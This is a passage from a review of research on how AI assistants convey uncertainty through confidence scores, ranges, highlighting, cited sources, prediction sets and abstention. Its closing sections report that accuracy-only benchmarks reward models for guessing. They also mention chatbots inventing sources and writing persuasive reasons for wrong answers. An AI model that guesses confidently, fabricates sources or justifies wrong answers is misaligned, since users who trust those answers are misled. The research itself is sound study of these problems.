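Without the warning, people's decisions were about 5 points less accurate when the AI's stated confidence was 10 points too high or too low. With it, people took much less advice from the overconfident AI, but they overcorrected. They followed it less often than others followed the well-calibrated AI, although both AIs were equally accurate, and their final decisions did not improve significantly. They had concluded that the AI's answers were unreliable, when only its confidence scores were. The warning may have encouraged this, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right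 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Li and colleagues conclude that the real solution is to calibrate the scores. A developer would surely do better to correct an 80% to 70% before displaying it than to display 80% with a note that it is too high.

People can make this correction themselves if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge, over 50 rounds, whether an AI had correctly picked the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants found out after each judgement whether the AI had been right. Those with an overconfident AI had to learn that an answer given at less than about 75% confidence was usually wrong. Their share of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten.

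Li and Steyvers describe how people interpret a score with a formula like the one for temperature scaling, except that people do the adjusting in their heads. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that a person infers from it, then:

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. At the start, *b* averaged about 0.60 and *w* about 0.69. With those values, people would read 85% as 86% but 30% as 50%. New users may therefore take high scores at face value and underreact to low ones, which would fit the weak effect of low confidence in the screenshot experiment. However, *w* varied widely between people, so many would read the numbers quite differently from this average.

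The experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence scores for right and wrong answers differed so much that a perfect judge could have been correct 97% of the time (an AUC of almost 1). Even so, when the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the new meaning. People who occasionally ask a chatbot about unrelated topics, such as a rash or a tax form, don't get the fifty rounds of practice with feedback that participants had.

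### Ranges around an estimate

When the answer is a quantity, such as a cost or a number of days, the assistant can give a range instead of a confidence score. Advisers might worry that a range makes them look unsure. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested this in 12 experiments with 17,615 people, who predicted sports results, deaths from COVID-19 or the preferences of other survey participants. After making their own prediction, people saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, either alone or with a range. For example, one model predicted 146,000 American deaths from COVID-19 by August 2020, with a 95% chance that the number would be between 140,000 and 158,000.

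In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice more when it included a range. The difference was typically about three percentage points and was significant in only seven experiments. So ranges are unlikely to discourage users from following advice, at least when everyone knows that the future is uncertain.

However, in one experiment, some people saw sensible forecasts and others saw forecasts with large random errors. Adding a range increased reliance by about the same amount in both groups. Ranges are therefore no better than hedges at protecting people from a system that can't detect its own errors.

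People seem to use an adviser's range partly to check their own estimate. Gaertig and Simmons found that showing a range made people more likely to follow the advice mostly when their first prediction fell outside it. In the experiment on other people's preferences, people outside the 75% range chose the advice 44.8% of the time when they saw the range and 37.1% when they did not. For people inside it, the figures were 23.4% and 25.4%, not a significant difference. This behaviour is sensible if the range is accurate. But in a baseball experiment where the adviser's guesses were random, people outside the range followed them 58.8% of the time with the range and 45.8% without it, even though participants' own predictions were better on average. An assistant that invents a plausible range could therefore lead users to abandon good estimates.

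People followed the advice 40.6% of the time when the adviser gave a 75% range and 40.8% of the time when the adviser gave a 95% range. Both ranges described the same forecast, so people had no reason to respond differently. If the best guess is 56, for example, "a 75% chance of 50 to 62" and "a 95% chance of 46 to 66" express about the same amount of doubt. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore the width of a range. To find out whether people notice doubt, researchers would need to compare forecasts that differ in uncertainty, with the same percentage attached to each range.

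An assistant can also give a range for its own accuracy. Nguyen (2026) registered a trial of this in August, titled *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*. Nguyen plans to have 300 people estimate the calories in photographed meals, see an AI's estimate and revise their own. Some will read that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases, some that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, and some nothing about its accuracy. The range is centred on 80, so any difference between the first two groups must come from how precise the statements are. Nguyen expects the range to reduce reliance among people who dislike unknown odds and increase it among people who like them, in which case the average could hide both effects. The trial is due to run until 31 December 2026 and has no results yet.

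Even a precise statement of overall accuracy may not persuade people to rely on a good system. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, they would have done far better by copying it. The more confident people were in their own first answer, the less likely they were to accept a conflicting answer from the AI.

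### Weather forecasts and bus times

Weather forecasting provides some of the most encouraging evidence that untrained people can use probabilities. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports a series of experiments on decisions such as whether to take precautions against bad weather. People consistently made better decisions when forecasts included estimates of uncertainty, although the best format depended on the situation. In experiments published in 2012 and 2013, Joslyn and LeClerc also found that probabilities improved people's decisions.

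A probability is useful here because people stand to lose different amounts. Suppose the forecast gives a 20% chance of frost, and covering the plants costs £5 and saves them if frost comes. A gardener with £100 of seedlings should cover them whenever the chance of frost is above 5%, but a neighbour with £15 of seedlings should wait until it is above 33%. Advice to "cover your plants tonight" would therefore be right for the gardener and wrong for the neighbour, and a forecast that gave only the expected temperature would not help either of them much. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggest that a range could also increase trust, because a forecast seems less wrong if the actual weather falls within it.

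Graphs can also help with repeated decisions. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) compared ten ways of showing on a phone screen when a bus would arrive. Participants decided when to go to the stop, then saw the result of each decision after the computer drew an arrival time at random from the forecast. They could earn more by waiting less, which gave them a reason to care about the result.

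People shown a plot of 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time. The true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 points. Decisions were already fairly good with a single time, and the dots closed more than half of the remaining gap to the best possible payoff. The dots also made people's decisions more consistent from one trip to the next.

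A cumulative curve, which rises from 0% to 100% as time passes, worked nearly as well as the dots. Its height at any moment is the chance that the bus has already come. The result is perhaps surprising, since designers often think the public would find such a curve hard to read. A more familiar hill-shaped curve did worse, probably because readers have to compare areas under it instead of counting dots or reading a height. A written probability also helped less than the dots, and its value depended on which probability the text gave. For example, "An 80% chance of arriving in 5 minutes or later" is not much use to someone who wants to know the chance for 8 minutes.

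People needed practice to get the full benefit. With the best displays, their decisions improved by about 5 percentage points during the experiment. Bus passengers get this practice every day, but patients seldom would, because few people have the same operation twice. The forecasts were also accurate by design, because the computer generated the arrival times from them. An assistant would need good data on recovery times to draw an accurate plot for the courier.

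Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023, cited by Warren and colleagues) proposed visualising AI uncertainty to make lay people slow down and think more carefully. But people have to understand a graph like this first. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a staffing tool misread its uncertainty graph even with an explanatory note. One asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?" In pilot tests by Fernandes and colleagues, some people took a note that a bus was running late as a measure of uncertainty. The forecast already allowed for the delay, so the researchers removed the note.

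### Numeracy and common misreadings

The formats in this section demand different levels of numeracy, the ability to understand and work with numbers. Counting six dots out of twenty requires very little arithmetic, while getting from an 80% range to the chance of missing a particular deadline would be too hard for many people who are confident with percentages. A format can therefore improve average performance even though some people find it too difficult to gain anything from it. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) examined whether cognitive and demographic differences affect how well people use probabilistic forecasts. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the best displays would benefit most users, not only the most skilled, because they both raised average performance and reduced variation.

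Frequencies can also replace difficult arithmetic with counting, particularly when a problem involves several percentages. Suppose an app that examines photographs of moles flags 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles, and that 1% of the moles people photograph are melanomas. Many people would guess that a flagged mole is very likely to be cancer. The calculation is easier with what psychologists call natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in a single group:

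- Of 1,000 moles, 10 are melanomas and 990 are harmless.
- The app flags 9 of the 10 melanomas.
- It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless moles.
- So 9 of the 108 flagged moles, or about 8%, are melanomas.

The app flags 90% of melanomas, but a worried user could easily mistake that figure for the chance that a flagged mole is a melanoma, which is 8%. An assistant that gave only the 90% would therefore cause unnecessary fear. An 8% chance is still ample reason to see a doctor, though, and a user told only that figure might think the result is less urgent than it is.

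LeClerc notes two problems with small probabilities: people sometimes treat a chance close to zero as no risk at all, and events can seem less likely to people who learn about them through repeated experience than to people who read a description. In the earlier example of the person with a swollen calf, the threshold for going to urgent care was about 1%. A reader who treats 2% as no risk would stay at home when they should go.

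People's choices also depend on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. LeClerc describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one option would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble.

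The courier might think standby unnecessary if told there is "a 70% chance that two weeks will be enough", but prudent if told there is "a 30% chance that you will need longer". An assistant can avoid favouring either wording by giving both figures, as in "Of 100 people like you, 70 are back at work within two weeks and 30 are not."

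## Marking doubtful passages, giving reasons and citing sources

Suppose a chatbot's answer about labetalol makes four statements, and the model's confidence is 98% for what the drug treats, 97% for how often to take it, 60% for the starting dose and 99% for a common side effect. If its errors are independent, the whole answer has about a 56% chance of being right. A patient who sees only "56%" knows that something may well be wrong, but not that it is probably the dose. Looking up the dose, and correcting it if necessary, would raise the chance that everything is right to 94%, while doing the same for how often to take the drug would raise it only to 58%.

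An assistant can draw the patient's attention to the dose by marking it or by explaining why it is doubtful. Like every format based on the model's own confidence, both methods miss errors made with high confidence. A link to the official leaflet could expose such an error, but only if the patient opens it.

### From log probability to colour

Villavicencio and colleagues built three displays for the same medical answers. For the single score, they asked GPT-4o-mini to state a percentage with its answer and drew the uncertainty as the red part of a horizontal bar. For the diagram, the model split its answer into a central claim and several arguments, labelled each argument as supporting or attacking the claim, and gave it an uncertainty score. People could inspect the claim and arguments as linked boxes.

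The shading of individual words used token probabilities, which the software reports as logarithms. A log probability of 0 means the model was certain of the token, and more negative values mean it was less likely. Since a long word can consist of several tokens, the researchers averaged their log probabilities and converted the average into a score for the word:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

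Suppose the model writes "labetalol" as three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 95%. Their log probabilities are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.051, which average −0.283. Because exp(−0.283) is about 0.75, the word gets an uncertainty of 25% and a fairly pale red background. A word with an uncertainty of 80% would have a much darker background. People could point at a word to see its exact score, and could hide the shading on words that scored below a threshold they chose.

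Multiplying the three probabilities instead would give "labetalol" an uncertainty of 57%, so long words would tend to look doubtful just because they have more tokens. Averaging avoids this, but it also makes a single doubtful token harder to notice. The shading here is faint even though the model gave the middle token a probability of only 50%.

No display improved accuracy, but the shading made people agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it provided "local reassurance". When a few words are red, readers may assume somebody has checked the rest. The researchers found no sign that the shading's effect on agreement depended on whether the answer was right. Some participants called the shading an "attention guide", while others called it "visual noise".

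The diagram discouraged people from checking. People who saw it searched the web less and opened the links in the AI's answer on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty. In the final questionnaire, 12 of the 48 people who saw the diagram said they had not verified the answers, compared with five who saw the single score and four who saw the shading. The researchers think people may have treated studying the diagram as a form of checking. If so, that was a mistake, because everything in the diagram came from the same model as the answer.

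The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in appearance and in the method used to estimate confidence. The researchers didn't select answers with good confidence estimates, so more reliable estimates might have made any of the displays more useful.

### Improbable words and likely errors

A more basic problem with shading based on token probabilities is that an improbable word need not be wrong. After "Labetalol", a model might be equally likely to write "lowers", "reduces", "treats" or "is". Whichever it picks has a probability of about 25%, so the word gets an uncertainty of 75% and a dark background. A patient relying on the shading would question that word, even though all four could begin a correct sentence. If the model has also learned the wrong dose and gives "500" a probability of 98%, the number's background stays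 almost white and the patient would trust it.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether it is better to mark likely errors. Their 30 participants were employees of a large technology company who could program, so they were not lay users, but errors in code are easier to identify than errors in medical advice. Each participant corrected three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model, in 2022. One program had no highlighting, one had its least probable tokens highlighted, and one had highlights on the tokens that at least four of six other programmers had edited when they corrected it beforehand. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text.

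One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted zero to every result. The highlighting based on edits marked only that zero. The highlighting based on probability marked words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return", all of which were correct.

| | No highlighting | Improbable tokens | Tokens that others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
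| Tests that the corrected program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that participants changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the highlighting (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Marking improbable tokens was no better than marking nothing. Participants worked significantly faster when the highlights showed likely edits than when they showed improbable tokens, and they found the likely-edit highlights more useful. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 30 people and a time limit that many reached.

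However, the better highlights came from people who had already corrected the same programs. Like the well-placed hedges in the puzzle experiment described earlier, they relied on information that an assistant wouldn't have about a new answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on records of programmers' edits to predict likely edits in new code. Even the better highlights were incomplete. With the unwanted zero deleted, the program passed all the tests, but it would still have failed in one case that the tests didn't cover.

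Token probabilities can be more useful if the display marks only certain words. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) coloured only measurements. There are few ways to write a measurement, so a low probability is more likely to reflect doubt about the fact than a choice between synonyms. In spring 2023, the researchers asked 120 Americans to choose delivery vehicles with a lot of cargo space for their length, using a search tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain text, another saw measurements in red if their token probability was 50% or lower, and a third also saw the remaining measurements in green.

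On the last of the three comparisons, where the tool often gave wrong measurements, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw red markings and 58% of those who saw red and green. The groups did about equally well on the first two comparisons, where the measurements were mostly right. Their ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly.

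The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Nineteen people with plain text began both the second and third comparisons by asking the tool directly which vehicle was better. Only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question, and all 19 got the third comparison wrong. Among people with coloured measurements who began this way, there were 5 follow-ups from 24 people on the second comparison and 15 from 31 on the third. The people with coloured measurements therefore checked more often when there was an error to find, as a good format should encourage them to do.

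But the researchers had made this unusually easy. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first in the third comparison. Wrong figures therefore tended to have low confidence, and asking again produced the right ones. A real assistant might show some wrong figures in green, or repeat an error when asked again. The experiment is good evidence that colours can help people when the colours mark actual errors and asking again corrects them. In the medical experiment, the shading was a poorer guide to errors, and checking an answer meant finding and understanding medical information.

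### A list of what to check

Mei and colleagues built U-Lens to mark likely errors in the ordinary text of long chatbot answers. They took 7,059 passages from 150 AI-written answers and had another AI model use web searches to label each passage as supported or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from token probabilities and similar signals. U-Lens uses the predictions to list the most doubtful passages first. For each one, it explains what might be wrong, such as a confused location, and suggests how to check it. It can also point out statements that seem to conflict.

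Eighteen regular chatbot users aged 18 to 26 tested U-Lens. They prepared background material for a classmate from answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and could check only five statements in each answer. Each person used U-Lens for one answer and, for another, saw every sentence labelled as having low, medium or high support. The labels came from the same statistical model that U-Lens used, so the comparison tested the presentation of doubt more than the quality of the estimates.

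| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks (out of five) spent on statements with no error | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in time and wasted checks were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgements was not. Nearly all the statements that people checked with U-Lens contained an error, so they must have failed to recognise roughly a quarter of the errors they looked into, even with an encyclopedia page for comparison.

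Thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would otherwise have assumed were right, such as where somebody was born. But six worried that it fragmented their reading or made them overlook unmarked text. One said of a possible error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Any marking system can lead people to overlook unmarked errors, and this risk probably grows as the system improves, because people have less reason to read the rest carefully. Participants followed U-Lens's main recommendation, such as looking at Wikipedia or asking another model, in only 43 of 90 checks.

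### Explaining why the answer is uncertain

When an assistant gives a wide range for the price of a house, it could explain that it has seen few houses like this one, or that similar houses sell for very different prices. A user given the first reason might reasonably look for a better-informed adviser, while a user given the second would do better to budget for a wide range of prices.

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on explanations of this kind. One showed people both sources of uncertainty at once. The other explained only one source to each of its 80 participants, all American adults, who estimated the prices of 12 houses. After each estimate, they saw a price range from a simulated AI and could revise their answer. Half were told that the ranges reflected "data uncertainty", meaning chance, and half that they reflected "knowledge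 uncertainty", meaning gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone first had to read a tutorial and pass a test on the explanation.

The width of the range affected how far people revised their estimates, but the explanation made no significant difference. When a very narrow range excluded their first estimate, people moved about 88% of the way to the middle of the range, and they moved less as the ranges widened. This decline was about one and a half times as steep for people who had read that the AI lacked knowledge, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). With only 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

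Participants could also respond to the explanation only by changing a number. They could not ask an estate agent or set money aside, so the experiment couldn't show whether the explanation would have led them to a more sensible next step. The research on investors described earlier gives some reason to expect that it would. To help a house buyer, an assistant could skip the technical labels and say whether a local estate agent could narrow the range.

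### Reasons that support the answer

Assistants more often give reasons for their answer than for their doubt. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how such reasons and links to sources affect reliance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In August 2024, they gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers included a paragraph of reasons, three links, both or neither. The researchers prepared the text with ChatGPT-4o and took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

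The last two columns of the table apply the earlier formula for overall accuracy to an AI that is right 50% or 95% of the time. Kim and colleagues did not make this calculation.

| What came with the answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall, AI right 50% of the time | Overall, AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
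| Reasons | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Reasons made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which very few formats have done. Sources alone protected people best against errors. But if people behaved the same way with a better AI, they would make more correct decisions with both sources and reasons once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

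The accuracy figures for wrong answers are very low partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study got right. Wrong answers therefore seemed plausible, and people who saw neither reasons nor sources accepted 78% of them, compared with 67% of the right answers. People would probably catch more errors on questions where their intuition was a better guide.

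Reasons can persuade people so easily because a language model can write them for almost any answer. The researchers got reasons for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct. Users may not realise this. In a separate study, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that many thought its reasons described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answer. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. One said that ChatGPT was trained to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful.

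Reasons sometimes reveal an error. Three of the 12 sets of reasons for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One set included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People answered correctly 30% of the time when the reasons contained a contradiction, compared with 17% when the reasons for a wrong answer were consistent. They still accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time, even though the evidence against it was in the same paragraph. Since only three questions had contradictory reasons, other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

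Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This would avoid the problem with improbable words, because two contradictory statements cannot both be true. But it would miss errors that are consistent with the rest of the answer, and stronger models may make more of these errors and fewer obvious contradictions.

### How often people open the sources

Sources could help because people read them, or because people take the presence of links as a sign that the answer is reliable. In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where they could. They did so slightly less often when the answer also gave reasons, although this difference was not quite significant.

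| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without sources | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources available, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a link were right more often, especially when the AI was wrong, but took about twice as long (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). The sources may not explain all of this difference, since people who open links are probably more careful in other ways too. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. The researchers had found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, so perhaps people did not find the relevant sentence or did not read far enough.

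If so, an assistant could help by quoting the sentence that supports its claim next to the link. In the labetalol answer, that would be the line from the leaflet that gives the starting dose. Some of the 12 people whom Mei and colleagues interviewed before designing U-Lens similarly asked for links from individual claims to the original text. Kim and colleagues also suggest placing sources above the reasons, where people are more likely to notice them.

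Links can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, people's confidence in their final answer averaged 4.92 on a seven-point scale without sources and 5.43 with them. Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. In the experiment with 5,151 people described earlier, source icons also produced more trust than percentages. The added trust is harmless if the sources support the answer. But earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that AI search tools often made statements their sources did not support and that chatbots sometimes invented sources. In those cases, people who judge an answer by whether it has links would be better off without the links.

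How much people check depends on the setting. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no uncertainty display opened links on more than half of the questions, twice as often as in the experiment with Theta. The questions were about health, the links and a search box were prominent on the screen, and the participants were well educated and often already wary of chatbots. Someone asking a chatbot a quick question on a phone has less to prompt them to check.

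People also check less when a tool gives them a complete answer. In another experiment with delivery vehicles, Spatharioti and colleagues had 90 people use either a search tool based on GPT-3.5, which gave direct answers without links, or an ordinary search engine. In a comparison involving a vehicle whose cargo space the AI tended to get wrong, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, against 47% with the AI tool. Nobody who received a wrong answer from the AI tried to check it with another query. Yet people rated the two tools as equally reliable and much preferred the AI, rating the experience 4.4 out of 5, against 3.1 for the search engine. The AI tool also cut the average time per comparison from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, partly because people did not visit the pages where they would have found the correct figure.

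## Offering several answers, asking a question or declining to answer

Hedges, percentages and highlights all show doubt about a single answer. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggested that people who learn an answer is doubtful often don't know a better one. An assistant can instead list several possible answers, ask the user for missing information, or decline to answer so that the user looks elsewhere.

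### How to build a list with a known error rate

A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose an app looks at a photograph of a rash and gives each possible diagnosis a probability. Its developer would take three steps:

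1. **Score past cases.** The developer collects photographs with confirmed diagnoses and notes the probability the app gave to the correct one. For 19 invented patients, these are 97%, 95%, 94%, 92%, 90%, 88%, 85%, 81%, 77%, 72%, 66%, 60%, 53%, 47%, 40%, 33%, 24%, 15% and 4%.
2. **Find the cutoff.** The developer looks for the highest cutoff that would have kept the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. Here it is 15%, which keeps 18 of the 19.
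3. **List every answer that passes.** For a new patient, the app shows every diagnosis with a probability of 15% or more.

| New patient | The app's probabilities | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Eczema 93%, psoriasis 4%, ringworm 3% | Eczema |
| B | Eczema 48%, ringworm 30%, psoriasis 16%, shingles 6% | Eczema, ringworm, psoriasis |

The length of the list therefore shows how unsure the app is. The 90% comes from counting the new patient as the twentieth case. If new patients resemble the old ones, the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The list includes it if it ranks in the top 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

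This guarantee is an average over cases and doesn't apply to each list. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 patients have common rashes and the list contains the right diagnosis for 96% of them, but for only 36% of the 100 with rare rashes. The average is 90%, but a patient with a rare rash who reads "there is a 90% chance that your diagnosis is on this list" is badly misinformed. Hullman and colleagues note that even some researchers wrongly describe these lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Even the average guarantee can fail if the new patients differ from the old ones, for example if the developer used photographs of adults and parents use the app for children.

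### An experiment with lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists in a preregistered experiment with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as an athlete or a company. Each task had 10 or 20 possible answers. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal list whose length varied. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and the screen showed how often.

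People with conformal lists were significantly more accurate than both other groups on every task. The table converts the published effect sizes into the chance that a random person with a conformal list would score higher than a random person from another group, assuming normally distributed scores. If the lists made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

| Task | Average length of conformal list | Chance of beating someone with no help | Chance of beating someone with three fixed suggestions |
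|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 answers | 71% | 64% |
| Emotions | 2.5 answers | 76% | 61% |
| Names | 1.8 answers | 76% | 69% |

On the emotion task, people got 59.1% right with conformal lists and 55.4% with three fixed suggestions. The conformal lists saved significant time only on the task with names.

The lists helped most when they contained a single answer, so much of the gain came from cases where the model offered no alternatives. Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw one answer with a percentage, so the experiment can't show that a list is better than that simpler format.

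They also reran parts of the experiment with 150 more people. Slightly longer lists on the emotion task gave an accuracy of 56.9%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. With a weaker image model, people did considerably worse. Even the better model was poor at recognising some objects, such as batteries and mobile phones, and people who saw its lists for those objects tended to be less accurate than people with no help.

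None of the three tasks involved health or finance, and participants learned the correct answer after every question, so the evidence for lay users of a health or money assistant is indirect. Babbar and colleagues also gave people conformal lists in an earlier test in 2022, but Cresswell and colleagues point out that Babbar's team picked the images by hand, which invalidates the guarantee.

### What a list leaves out

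On two of the three tasks, people given the model's lists of possible answers were less accurate than the model's first choice alone. On the emotion task, the first choice was right 67% of the time, compared with 59% for people with the lists. One likely reason is that Cresswell and colleagues deliberately hid the model's ranking and probabilities.

A prediction set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so even a perfectly rational user may not know how to use it. Hullman and colleagues see this as a basic problem with prediction sets. Suppose the rash app shows two patients the same list, "eczema, ringworm". Its probabilities are 80% and 18% for the first patient, and 50% and 48% for the second. The first should probably start by treating eczema, while the second has good reason to get a test before treating anything.

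One strategy that suits a list without probabilities is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite research showing that prediction sets are optimal for people who decide this way. The strategy is sensible when one item on the list is dangerous, but most people would not want to plan for the worst every time they have a rash.

Even a cautious user can't plan for a condition that isn't on the list. In the earlier example of the swollen calf, the assistant estimated a 10% chance of a blood clot. With a cutoff of 15%, the list would contain only "strained muscle", although the person should go to urgent care if the chance of a clot is above about 1%. The method counts every missing answer as one error, whether it is a clot or a bruise. A developer could set a much lower cutoff for dangerous conditions.

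Showing a probability next to each answer would solve the ranking problem, but the probabilities would then have to be calibrated. Much of the appeal of conformal prediction is that it works without calibrated probabilities.

### When "I don't know" is the better answer

Abstention means declining to answer, or referring the user elsewhere, because confidence is too low. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes clear when a model should do it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right:

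expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper has 2, which is a mistake.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right then scores an average of 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6 points, so the model should give it. At 75% the average is zero. At 60% it is 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know".

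As with the decision to check an answer, the right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). For example, if a wrong dose of labetalol does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is about 98%. Kalai and colleagues think estimating the harm for every question and user is impractical, so they suggest stating a threshold in the question.

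A model that can't give a precise answer with enough confidence may be able to give a vaguer one. For example, its confidence might be only 40% that somebody's birthday is 30 September but 90% that it is in autumn. Similarly, an assistant could explain what labetalol treats and refer the user to the leaflet for the dose.

### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the same rule with a threshold of zero, so a guess can never lower the score. A model that guessed 365 birthdays it didn't know would get about 364 wrong but still score about 1 point on average, compared with 0 for answering "I don't know" every time. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

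Developers use scores on these tests to choose training data, methods and model versions, which favours models that guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two OpenAI models from 2025. They gave both models SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, with and without an instruction never to decline.

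| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to decline | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The last row shows that by declining to answer, GPT-5-mini loses about 6 right answers per hundred questions and avoids about 56 wrong ones.

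The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, also causes guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the share of questions about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model answers falsely after this stage should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should give false answers to at least about 20% of questions about birthdays. Later training can teach a model to decline instead, but a test that rewards only accuracy discourages this.

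### How often current models decline

Leading models now differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, covers factual questions in six areas, including health, law and business. The table shows two of the highest-scoring models on the October 2026 version. Some percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

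| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

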